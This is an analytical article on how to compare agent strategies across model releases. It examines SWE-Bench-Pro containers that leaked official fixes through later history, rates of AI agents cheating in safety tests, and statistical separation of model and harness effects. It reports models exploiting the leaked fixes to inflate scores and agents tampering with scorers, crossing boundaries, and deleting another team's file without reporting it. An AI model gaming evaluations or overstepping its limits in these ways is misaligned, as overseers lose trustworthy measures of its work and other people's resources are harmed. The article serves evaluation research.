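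The Deep-SWE comparison is better controlled than the SWE-Bench-Verified one because all three releases had the same prompt and effort label. For SWE-Bench-Verified, the paper lists settings for Opus 4.6 but not for the two later releases. The successful runs also cover different tasks for different models. Opus 5's include tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed, and these are probably harder.

Measuring time as a share of the run adds another ambiguity. If a model completes its fix on call 20 and then makes 5 more calls, the fix comes 80% of the way through the run. If it instead makes 30 more calls to check its work, the figure is 40%, even though the fix still took 20 calls. Counting the calls before and after the fix separately would show whether newer Opus models find the fix faster or spend longer checking it.

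## Shortcuts to the answer and other strategies nobody listed in advance

A detector built from a list can find only what its author thought to include. Gupta and colleagues used a judging model to assign each tool call in coding runs a type from a fixed list. One type was version control, meaning any use of the record of a repository's changes. A call to check the model's own edits and a call to look up the official fix would presumably both get that label, so a reader couldn't distinguish them from the counts.

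Looking up the fix is a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without doing the work the task's designers wanted to test. Lists of strategies are especially likely to omit shortcuts, because designers usually block the ones they foresee.

### Later history in SWE-Bench-Pro

Each SWE-Bench-Pro task starts from a real repository in its state before a particular change. Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers (packaged copies of the repository and the software it needs) also included later history, where a model could find the official fix with ordinary commands. Their generic prompt neither suggested looking at the history nor forbade it. Programmers often read a repository's history while debugging, so a model could come across the fix without setting out to cheat.

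To detect use of the shortcut, the researchers searched the trajectories for a command that displayed the exact commit containing the official fix. They counted a run only if it also solved the task. The count is a lower bound because it misses runs where the model saw the same code in a longer listing, a neighbouring commit or a later release. It also excludes runs that looked up the fix and still failed, so it isn't an adoption rate.

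To estimate how much the shortcut raised scores, they removed the later history, left the working files unchanged and ran the models again. The table shows the most affected models and, for three of them, an earlier release. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Original containers | Later history removed | Gap, in points | Solved runs that displayed the fix, share of all runs |
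|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 | 18.1% |

The paper says the leak inflated pass rates "by up to 6.9%", but the figure is in percentage points. Opus 4.6's original score was 14% higher than its score without the later history. The 6.9-point maximum covers only the 13 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models in the main comparison. Qwen3-Coder Next, which the researchers tested separately with three other Qwen models, lost more than twice as much.

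Six of the 13 models had no confirmed use of the fix, and removing the later history changed their scores by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. That range is a rough guide to ordinary variation, and the drops for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are well outside it.

The leak affects how much progress these scores show between releases. In the original containers, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points, but with the later history removed, it trailed by 3.1. Sonnet 4.6's lead of 3.5 points over Sonnet 4.5 disappeared, and GPT-5.4's small lead over GPT-5.3 Codex became a small deficit. The margin of error for the difference between two scores is roughly 2.3 points, so only the Opus reversal is large enough to suggest that the newer model did worse. The Opus models also ran at different reasoning efforts, maximum for 4.6 and high for 4.5, which complicates the comparison because a model that explores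 for longer has more chances to come across the fix.

Opus 5 scored 79.5% in the original containers, 22 points above Opus 4.6, but the paper doesn't report its score with the later history removed. The 22 points could overstate or understate its progress, depending on whether it used the shortcut more or less than Opus 4.6 did. The SWE-Bench-Pro backtracking rates in the previous section also come from the original containers, where at least 8% of Opus 4.6's successful runs displayed the official fix.

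#### Telling the model to look

Gupta and colleagues also gave the four Qwen models a prompt that required them to consult the history before editing. Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%, although without this instruction it had apparently used the shortcut in fewer than 3% of runs. A low uninstructed rate therefore doesn't mean that a model can't exploit a shortcut.

The paper reports a gain of 17.1 points for this model and 21.1 for Qwen3-Coder Next. These figures compare instructed runs in the original containers with uninstructed runs in the cleaned ones, so they combine the effect of the instruction with the effect of cleaning the containers. Within the original containers, the instruction added 15.4 points for Qwen3.6 27B and only 6.8 for Qwen3-Coder Next, which already used the shortcut without being asked. Instructed runs in the cleaned containers would show how much of the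 gain came from reading earlier history, which is a legitimate way to debug.

### Finding patterns without a list

Searching old trajectories for a broad kind of behaviour can reveal unexpected shortcuts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool based on a language model to search the logs of its own agent tests for cheating. It found several cases of models obtaining solutions and of models satisfying the grading program without doing the task properly. This kind of search doesn't require a list of specific tricks, but someone must first suspect cheating, whereas open discovery starts with no particular behaviour in mind.

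*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a set of tests for which nobody could write a complete list of strategies. It turns 200 programs, including medical imaging and business software, into environments that an agent operates through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its hardest benchmark has one task per program, and many tasks take over 500 steps. Reading the trajectories is more reliable than relying on agents' own reports. The agents that built the environments often declared the work finished when screenshots showed it wasn't.

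Open discovery on runs like these can proceed in three stages. First, a judging model summarises what the agent did in each run, without access to whether the run succeeded. A model given the outcome might describe the same twenty minutes of clicking as "thorough checking" in a success and "aimless wandering" in a failure, so the summaries themselves would create a link between strategy and success. Hiding the score may not be enough, because the end of a trajectory can reveal the outcome.

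Second, a judge model reads the summaries in batches and proposes recurring patterns. Each batch should mix tasks, model versions and outcomes. A batch from a single spreadsheet program would mostly yield spreadsheet habits. If each version had its own batches, the judge might give the same habit different names, which would look like a difference between versions.

Third, a judge compares every run with the final list of patterns. The second stage can't provide reliable counts, because it may flag a pattern in one batch and miss it in another. In the third stage the patterns serve as a detector, which needs the same precision and recall checks as any other.

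#### Share of steps and share of runs

A report can count matched patterns as a share of steps or as a share of runs, and for shortcuts the two figures can differ greatly. Suppose 100 runs have 500 steps each, and in 30 of them the agent spends two steps opening a file that contains the answer. The shortcut appears in 30% of runs but makes up only 60 of 50,000 steps, or 0.12%. If every agent also spends 50 steps per run checking the screen, those checks make up 10% of steps. Ranking patterns by share of steps would put the shortcut near the bottom, although it may have decided the result in 30% of runs.

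The share of steps is more useful for questions about effort, such as how much of a run the model spends checking. The share of runs, or adoption rate, is better for any strategy that can determine the outcome in one or two steps.

#### Confirmation on fresh runs

Researchers can't use the same runs both to find a pattern and to confirm that it differs between versions. Among dozens of patterns, a few will appear to differ even if none do, and the largest observed difference will tend to exceed the true one because it ranked first partly by chance.

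To confirm a pattern, the researcher should write down its definition, finalise the judge's instructions, and then count the pattern in new runs of both versions. These runs can use the same tasks to test whether the difference is repeatable, or new tasks to test whether it generalises. A researcher who can't do more runs can set aside half of the tasks at the start for this count. The split should be by task, not by run, because a leaked answer is available in every run of the same task.

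A confirmed pattern may still have little effect on the score. Aggarwal and colleagues noticed that agents often stopped early and reported the task as finished, so they used a second model to review each run after it ended and give the agent feedback on what remained to be done. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on the long benchmark rose from 11.5% to 14.0%. That is 28 of the 200 tasks instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance if each condition had one run per task.

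### Cheating rates across models

Two organisations have published rates of cheating for several models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed runs in which models had to find hidden strings of text by exploiting security flaws. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. No prompt asked the models to cheat. The generic prompt in SWE-Bench-Pro didn't rule out looking at the history, so calling that "cheating" too would group together two quite different kinds of uninstructed behaviour.

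AISI used a language model to label whole trajectories and individual actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs per model. The drop from 67 runs for GPT-5.4 to 54 for GPT-5.5 is compatible with no change (p is about 0.2, treating the runs as independent). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8% (37 runs), and its difference from GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

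In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating benchmark with results for 20 models, some of them much newer. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, gives further results.

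| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Such behavior does harm but doesn't necessarily raise the agent's score, so a cheating rate under this definition can't be subtracted from a benchmark score to find the "honest" score.

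#### What 25 scenarios can support

Faisal describes the rates as shares of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario, so the tracker's wording, a share of runs, makes more sense.

The number of runs is less clear, but it is probably above 125 per model. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single run. But 1.1%, 4.1% and 62.8% aren't multiples of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have several variants.

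More repetitions wouldn't fully make up for the small number of scenarios. Suppose one model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, while a second cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. Both have a rate of 4%, but the first model's rate depends entirely on whether the test happens to include that one scenario. Resampling the 25 scenarios gives the first model an interval from 0% to 12%, however many times each scenario is run. The published interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is wide enough that its ranking against models with similar rates means little.

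Twenty-five scenarios are enough to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in situations like these, but not to establish a difference between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon. The results also suggest a real improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, since Opus 5's rate of 14.1% is well above the interval for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5's rate is uncertain too, and comparing the two models scenario by scenario would be a better test.

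Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, so the decline from Gemini 3.8 Flash is between 43 and 55 points, depending on the Gemini 4 model. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure hazards and did not sample them from users' work, so none of these rates is an estimate of how often an agent cheats in daily use.

### Skill, shortcut or both

When a newer version scores higher and also uses a shortcut more, the score may have risen because of skill, the shortcut or both. A single run can involve both. For example, a model might diagnose a fault correctly, write most of a repair, and then look up the official fix to check it. The trajectory shows that the model retrieved the fix, but not whether it needed it. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for a claim about behaviour.

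GPT-5.4's results suggest that it did not need many of its shortcuts. It displayed the official fix and solved the task in about 195 of its 3,655 runs, but had only about 121 fewer successes when the later history was removed. If all the lost successes came from those 195 runs, roughly 70 of those runs would have succeeded anyway. For Opus 4.6, the drop in successes was larger than the number of confirmed cases, probably because the model also found fixes in ways that the rule did not detect.

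This is why a tester can't correct a score just by finding the suspicious runs and adjusting for them. The next table shows the published figures after two such corrections, alongside the scores from the actual reruns.

| Model | Original score | Confirmed runs counted as failures | Confirmed runs left out | Rerun without later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
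| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 54.6% | 57.6% | 56.6% |

Counting the confirmed runs as failures corrects too little for Opus 4.6 and too much for GPT-5.4. Leaving them out corrects too little for all three models.

Rerunning with the shortcut closed is better, but it changes the task for every version, including those that never used the shortcut. In SWE-Bench-Pro this side effect seems to have been small, since models with no confirmed use of the shortcut scored about the same in both kinds of container. Other repairs could be more disruptive. Cutting off the internet to hide published answers would also stop a model from reading documentation. Models that rely on the shortcut may also waste steps looking for it after it is closed, much as some vision models kept requesting new crops when the harness returned random ones. Their scores would then be lower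 than if they had not looked for it.

Scores from before and after a shortcut is closed don't belong in the same series. To compare two releases, a tester needs to run both with the shortcut closed. Also running both with it open shows how much each gained from the shortcut, just as runs with and without a tool show how much each gained from the tool. If the older release is no longer available, the tester can't run it to get a missing score.

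A tester can also leave a shortcut in place on purpose. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in an existing set of terminal and coding tasks, so that software can record their use without a human reader or a judging model. Efroni also varied how much the prompt revealed about the shortcut, to find out whether a warning prevents only the tricks it describes or others too. Planting makes detection far more reliable and gives every model version the same shortcuts. But the detector again checks only for listed shortcuts, so a model could score zero on those while using one that the tester never noticed.

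## Eighty models compared: separating the model from its harness and task

Researchers who run a few models in one or two harnesses can easily mistake an effect of the harness for a habit of the model. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using as many models and harnesses as possible. They collected 345,667 public trajectories from 21 sources and looked for behaviour that stays with a model wherever it runs. They call their method A-B-D, short for "Agent Behavioral-Data".

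The researchers discarded runs that were too short to analyse and grouped the rest by model, task type and harness. They dropped groups with fewer than 10 runs, kept only models that had attempted at least two types of task, and sampled at most 30 runs per group. This left 27,803 runs from 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task, such as software engineering, web browsing and dialogue.

The sample is less varied than these totals suggest. Just over half of it comes from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work in a computer terminal. The researchers sorted that benchmark's tasks into six of their 12 types.

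### From steps to features

A step is one output from the model, including its reasoning, message and tool calls. A judging model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, read each step along with the eight before it. It picked out up to three short quotes and labelled each with one of ten kinds of behaviour.

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) derived the labels largely from descriptions of agents in research papers. Planning means deciding what to do next, reasoning means working on information the model already has, and executing means carrying out an action. The other seven are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or surroundings), retrieval, evaluating, deciding, reflecting, learning and memory.

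Zhao and colleagues then turned each sequence of labels into 211 features of four types. Suppose a run has six steps, labeled (1) planning and executing, (2) executing, (3) reasoning and planning, (4) planning and executing, (5) executing, and (6) evaluating.

| Type | Features | Example | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 12 | Planning's share of all labels | 3 of 9, or 33% |
| Co-occurrence | 46 | Steps with both planning and executing, relative to chance | 2 steps, with 2 expected, so 1.0 |
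| Transition | 103 | How often executing appears in the step after planning | 3 of 3, or 100% |
| Stage | 50 | Planning's share of labels in the early, middle and late thirds | 33%, 50% and 0% |

Another 107 features describe the model's choice of words, such as how often it writes "we", for a total of 318.

The labels are not very reliable. Gao and colleagues had two people independently label 20 sentences, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87), but the sentences came from research papers, which are much tidier than trajectories. Zhao and colleagues compared their judging model's labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight trajectories. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and, for evaluating, −0.16, which is worse than chance. The judge found planning in 22 steps and the human in 11.

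Random labelling errors would mostly average out over the study's 947,383 steps, but systematic ones would not. If the judge tends to label chatty narration as planning, a chatty model will get a high planning score in every run.

### Removing the effects of task and harness

To compare models that ran on different tasks and in different harnesses, the researchers fitted this equation separately for each feature:

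y_i = μ + α_t(i) + β_h(i) + γ_m(i) + e_i

- y_i is the feature's value in trajectory i, such as the share of labels that are planning.
- μ is the baseline value.
- α_t(i) is the effect of t(i), the type of task in that trajectory.
- β_h(i) is the effect of h(i), the harness.
- γ_m(i) is the effect of m(i), the model. The method assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²_model.
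- e_i is the remaining variation between runs, with mean 0 and variance σ².

This is a mixed-effects model because it treats the two kinds of effect differently. Task and harness effects are "fixed", which means they can take any value that fits the data. Model effects are "random", which means the method pulls them towards zero when there is little evidence. The adjusted value of the feature is then

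y_i(adjusted) = y_i − (α_t(i) + β_h(i)) + c

where c is the average of α + β over all trajectories. Adding it back keeps the feature's overall average unchanged.

A small example shows how the adjustment works. Suppose three models attempt the same tasks, and planning makes up these shares of their labels:

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | – |
| B | – | 55% |
| C | 30% | 45% |

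The harness explains all of B's 15-point lead over A in planning, because C also scores 15 points higher in harness 2 than in harness 1. If harness 1 has an effect of 0, harness 2 has an effect of 15, and all four groups are the same size, c is 7.5 and the adjusted value is 47.5% for both A and B.

Without C, nobody could tell what caused the 15-point difference between A and B. The models might be identical and harness 2 might add 15 points, or the harnesses might be identical and B might plan 15 points more than A. Harness 2 might even add 25 points while B plans 10 points less than A.

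Statistical software would still give an answer. This method would attribute the whole difference to the harness, because it lets harness effects take any value but pulls model effects towards zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore excluded harnesses that had run only one model. A similar problem can still affect whole families of models. If some harnesses ran only one company's models, and they ran nowhere else, the method would attribute any habit those models shared to the harnesses.

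Public data often lack the necessary overlap between harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found that 93 of the 111 models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appeared in only one harness. A-B-D requires each model to attempt two types of task, but a model may have attempted both in the same harness, so the requirement doesn't guarantee overlap.

#### When a harness affects models differently

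Overlap is enough only if a harness has the same effect on every model. Suppose harness 2 adds 15 points for C but nothing for B. B would have scored 55% in harness 1 as well, so its lead over A would be real. Statisticians call it an interaction when a harness's effect depends on the model, and the A-B-D equation has no term for it.

There is evidence of such an interaction in planning itself. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models on scientific tasks in two harnesses. In the first, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In the second, it sends each tool call in a structured format. Experts labelled 773 of the trajectories by hand. The table shows the share of their labels that marked an explicit plan, calculated from the published counts.

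| Model | ReAct | Structured calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2% (240 of 3,317) | 1.0% (34 of 3,414) |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% (33 of 2,646) | 2.3% (61 of 2,665) |

Claude stated plans far more often than GPT-4o in ReAct, but less than half as often with structured calls. The groups may contain somewhat different mixtures of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change for one model. No single adjustment for the harness could correct both models' figures.

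### Three filters

After the adjustment, the researchers kept only features that passed three tests.

| Test | Statistic | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable within a task | Correlation between two halves of the runs | 0.7 | 179 of 318 |
| Consistent across tasks | Average correlation between task types | 0.3 | 118 |
| Different between models | Share of variance that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

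For the first test, they took each combination of model and task type with at least five runs, split its runs at random into two halves and averaged the feature in each half. They calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Because each average used only half the runs, they corrected r to 2r / (1 + r), so an r of 0.54 becomes 0.70, which is just enough to pass. They did this for ten random splits and averaged the results.

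The second test checks whether models that score high on one type of task also score high on others. The researchers calculated the correlation in scores for every pair of task types with at least four models in common, then averaged the results. A correlation based on four models is very noisy, although averaging many pairs helps. Some pairs are two topics within Terminal-Bench, so the test is less demanding than a comparison between more distinct types of task, such as terminal work and customer service.

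The third test uses the intraclass correlation, σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_within), where σ²_within is the variance between runs of the same model. A feature can pass even if 90% of its remaining variation is between runs of the same model. Planning's share of labels had an intraclass correlation of 0.24, so a model's average is a weak predictor of how much it will plan in any one run.

Of the 79 surviving features, 31 describe actions and 48 describe wording. The share of labels marked "planning" survived, but the share marked "evaluating" did not. The study therefore doesn't show that how often a model checks its work is a stable trait. Agreement on the "evaluating" label was so poor that the study may have failed to measure this behavior.

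All three tests check only whether a measurement is repeatable. A measurement with a consistent labelling error could pass all three without measuring what its name suggests.

### Planning and deliberation

The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models. Each model gets a score for each group, or factor. The action features formed two factors, which together explain 78% of their variation. Models that score high on the "planful" factor state what they will do next at almost every step, while those that score high on the "deliberate" factor analyse what they have just seen before they act. Four other factors describe wording.

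Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest for planning, and GPT-5.1 scored lowest. A model with a low score can still work from a plan. In one Terminal-Bench run, GPT-5.1 planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands, which counts as little planning.

The factor is also simpler than its long list of features suggests, because many of the transition features largely repeat the frequency of planning. If a model plans in a random 80% of its steps, planning will follow evaluating, reasoning or anything else about 80% of the time.

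A high score also doesn't show that planning was uninstructed. The rules for cleaning the text mention messages with a field called "plan", so some harnesses may have included an instruction to write a plan. The harness effect accounts for the average effect of such an instruction, but not for differences in how readily models follow it.

Both factors were stable when the researchers repeated the whole analysis with each type of task left out in turn. The new factors matched the originals with a similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern. The researchers didn't report the same test for harnesses, which would show more directly whether the behaviour comes from the model.

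The scores allow some comparisons between releases. Zero is the average model, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Release | Planful | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first entry | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, second entry | −0.03 | −0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.53 | −0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.68 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | −2.65 | −1.16 |
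| GPT-5.2 | −1.62 | −0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.86 | −1.16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a date in its name and once without. These are probably the same model from different sources, which makes them an accidental A/A test. Their planful scores differ by 0.66, their deliberate scores by 0.44, and their scores on one of the wording factors by 3.04.

One pair gives only a rough idea of the error, but it shows that the difference in planfulness between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could easily be noise. The rises of 2.02 from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and 2.33 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 are much larger.

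### Plans in hidden reasoning

Of the 18 OpenAI models in the study, 15 have a planful score below zero. The OpenAI average is −1.04, compared with 0.31 for all other models. Whether a model is from OpenAI accounts for about a third of the variation in planful scores.

One possible reason is that the features draw on all the text in the record, including the model's reasoning. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its commercial reasoning models, while some other developers show theirs in full. If a model plans in reasoning that the record omits, the judge has nothing to quote, so the step counts as having no plan.

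The study doesn't control for whether a trajectory includes reasoning. The equation has no term for it, and the paper doesn't report results with the reasoning removed. The harness effect would correct for missing reasoning only if the harness omitted it for every model. If a model's developer withholds it, the difference becomes part of the model effect.

Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which have no separate reasoning stage, scored −1.10 and −1.18. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored −1.28 and −1.71, even though anyone who runs them can record their reasoning. OpenAI may have trained many of its models to announce fewer plans. Recalculating every score from messages and tool calls alone would show how much of the gap remains.

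### Release date and success

| Correlation with | Planful | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.42 | −0.24 |
| Task success | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Newer models tend to be more planful and slightly less deliberate. Release date accounts for about 18% of the variation in planfulness (the square of the 0.42 correlation) and 6% in deliberation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success", but a correlation between planfulness and success can't show that one causes the other.

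Newer models could be both more planful and more successful for unrelated reasons. The paper doesn't give the correlation between release date and success. If it were 0.7, the correlation between planfulness and success would be only about 0.13 after controlling for release date.

The success rates are also "raw", so the researchers apparently didn't adjust them for task and harness as they did the features. A model that mostly attempted easy tasks would look more successful. When the researchers sampled runs, they balanced successes and failures where they could. If the success rates come from that sample, the balancing would have pushed them towards 50%.

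The significance tests also treat the models as independent, but the 78 models with published scores come from only 11 developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. If each developer's models were all alike, there would be only 11 independent observations, and a correlation of 0.38 would have a p-value of about 0.25 instead of below 0.001. The correct p-value lies somewhere between these two. Analyzing changes within each developer's models would avoid much of the problem.

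An ablation is a better test of whether planning helps. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested two models on four types of medical task, with and without a planning tool in its harness that displays the current plan on every turn. Removing the tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks from 18% to about zero. The model also gave up sooner, with the median run falling from 176.5 turns to 63. On the other three types of task, its score changed by 2 points or less. The other model, Qwen3.6-35B, lost at most 4 points on any type.

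Planning support therefore helped one model persist with one kind of long task. The experiment tested a planning tool rather than the habit of stating plans, but it gives little reason to expect a general benefit from planning.

### Whether the model or the harness matters more

The harness seems to matter little in the AI-scientist study. Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in their two harnesses across eight scientific fields, in more than 25,000 runs. They measured the models' reasoning ability with separate questions. They attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to this ability and 1.5% to the harness.

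The similarity of the two harnesses probably explains part of this result. Both gave the models the same tools and tool descriptions and kept the history in the same simple way. They differed mainly in how the model had to write a tool call. The study therefore can't show the effect of changing the tools themselves, as coding harnesses often do.

Even this narrow difference mattered a lot for one of the three models. The success rates below are averages over the 17 combinations of field and difficulty.

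| Model | ReAct | Structured calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B did much worse than GPT-4o in ReAct but better with structured calls. On one task, building a model of a molecule on a surface, switching from ReAct to structured calls raised its score from 0% to 100%. Formatting errors are the likely cause, since 41% of its trajectories contained malformed responses, and missing closing tags were a common fault in ReAct. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight statistical models of success, but none had a term for the combination of model and harness, so the 1.5% doesn't include this effect.

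Splitting the variation in these six averages puts 77% with the model, 5% with the harness and 18% with the combination. Other studies that include the combination give these shares:

| Study and data | Model | Harness | Combination | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | – |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | – |
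| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The first row is the least reliable because few of its models ran in more than one harness. The second row keeps only models that ran in at least two harnesses, and harnesses that ran at least two of those models. But that left only 35 runs, and the interval for the harness share is wide, from 2% to 39%. In Bulut's analyses, the combination also includes variation between repeat runs, which Wang and colleagues measured separately.

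The medical study has the cleanest design, since it ran each of its five models three times in each of five harnesses. Its results also depended on the task. When the answer was somewhere in a long patient history, the harness and the model-harness combination together accounted for 40% of the variation.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Bulut's SWE-bench runs span three years of progress, with solve rates from 0.4% to 79.2%, so the model accounts for a large share of the variance. Suppose solve rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between models and 5 points between harnesses. With no interaction, the model's share is 225 / (225 + 25), or 90%. Among a few recent releases, the standard deviation between models might be only 3 points, and the model's share would then be 9 / (9 + 25), or 26%, with the same variation between harnesses.

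These shares also describe success rather than behaviour, which can depend much more on the harness, as the choice of file-reading commands did in coding. A-B-D doesn't show how much behaviour depends on the harness, because it removes the harness's average effect without reporting its size.

A stronger test of whether a behaviour belongs to the model would be to predict it in a harness left out of the analysis. Bulut did this for success on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ability estimates for 25 models, based on other harnesses, correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in the reference harness, Terminus 2. The same test would work for planning's share of labels, using the public trajectories that A-B-D collected.

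For new experiments, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends running each model in at least two harnesses and each harness with at least two models, then counting how often the ranking of two models reverses between harnesses. The ranking of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on planning statements reversed between the only two harnesses in which Ríos-García and colleagues compared them.

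## What the cases share and how to report a strategy across model versions

The seven cases differ in what the prompts asked for, how the researchers counted strategies, and what they compared the results with.

| Case | Guidance | Detector | Denominator | Control | What the researchers attributed | Releases compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in mathematics | No demonstrations or reward for using code | Any code run | Answers | Same base model trained without the tool | Higher scores, to training with code | No |
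| General-purpose computer | Prompt required code and encouraged installing packages | Pattern rules of unknown accuracy | Turns | Same model without the computer | Higher scores, to the computer | No |
| Long texts in Python | Prompt gave examples of delegating | Examples, no counts | None | Rerun without sub-calls | Higher scores on some tasks, to sub-calls | No |
| Zooming into images | Tool description | Any zoom call | Questions, split by tool-free result | Same checkpoint without the tool | Most improvement, to the model itself | No, checkpoints only |
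| Software repair | Prompt advised reproducing the fault and testing | Parser checked against six models | Runs, calls or file reads | A/A test | Different habits, to model, harness and effort | Yes |
| Looking up the official fix | Prompt didn't mention it | One exact command | All runs | Rerun with the fix removed | Up to 6.9 points in the main comparison, to the leak | Yes |
| Eighty models | Varied across 50 harnesses | Judging model that agreed poorly with a human | Labels | Statistical adjustment for task and harness | Stable traits, to the model | Yes, by release date |

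None of the researchers counted strategies by asking the models how they work, which was wise. When Zhao and colleagues compared the models' planning scores with their answers to a personality questionnaire, the correlation with self-rated conscientiousness was only 0.12.

The cases differ most in how much the tool contributes. In mathematics, the model trained with code scored 16 points above a similar model trained without it. Ma and colleagues found that most of their vision models' improvement would have happened without the zoom tool. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Code can do arithmetic that a small model gets wrong, whereas a crop often enlarges something the model could already see.

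Gupta and colleagues came closest to a full test of one strategy across versions. They reran successive releases with the shortcut removed, but they used only one harness, and their detector missed an unknown share of cases. Badertdinov and Golubev ran an A/A test and examined several harnesses, but they didn't block any strategy to measure its effect. A tester can combine the two designs.

### Three claims about a new version

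People often say that a new version does better thanks to a strategy. That statement combines three claims, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The new version adopts the strategy more often | Adoption rates on the same tasks with the same guidance, and a detector checked on both versions |
| It gains more when it uses the strategy | For each version, the difference in score between runs with and without the strategy on the same tasks |
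| It gains because of the strategy | Reruns with the strategy blocked and everything else unchanged |

Suppose the strategy is searching a long file before reading it. A tester has 100 tasks that each require one fact from one long file, so every run contains one occasion to search. Five runs per task give 500 runs for each version.

Comparing all runs that searched with all runs that didn't would be misleading, because a model may search mostly when the question contains an obvious keyword, and those questions may be easier. Comparing runs of the same task removes that problem but can leave others. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of tasks in simulated applications, where information from one task helps with later ones. In two of the applications, it compared requests that the same model attempted within the same task. Agents fulfilled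 95.3% of requests when they had already saved everything they needed, and 71.3% when they hadn't. The paper rightly calls this gap descriptive, since the requests could still differ in their order or in how much of the agent's budget remained.

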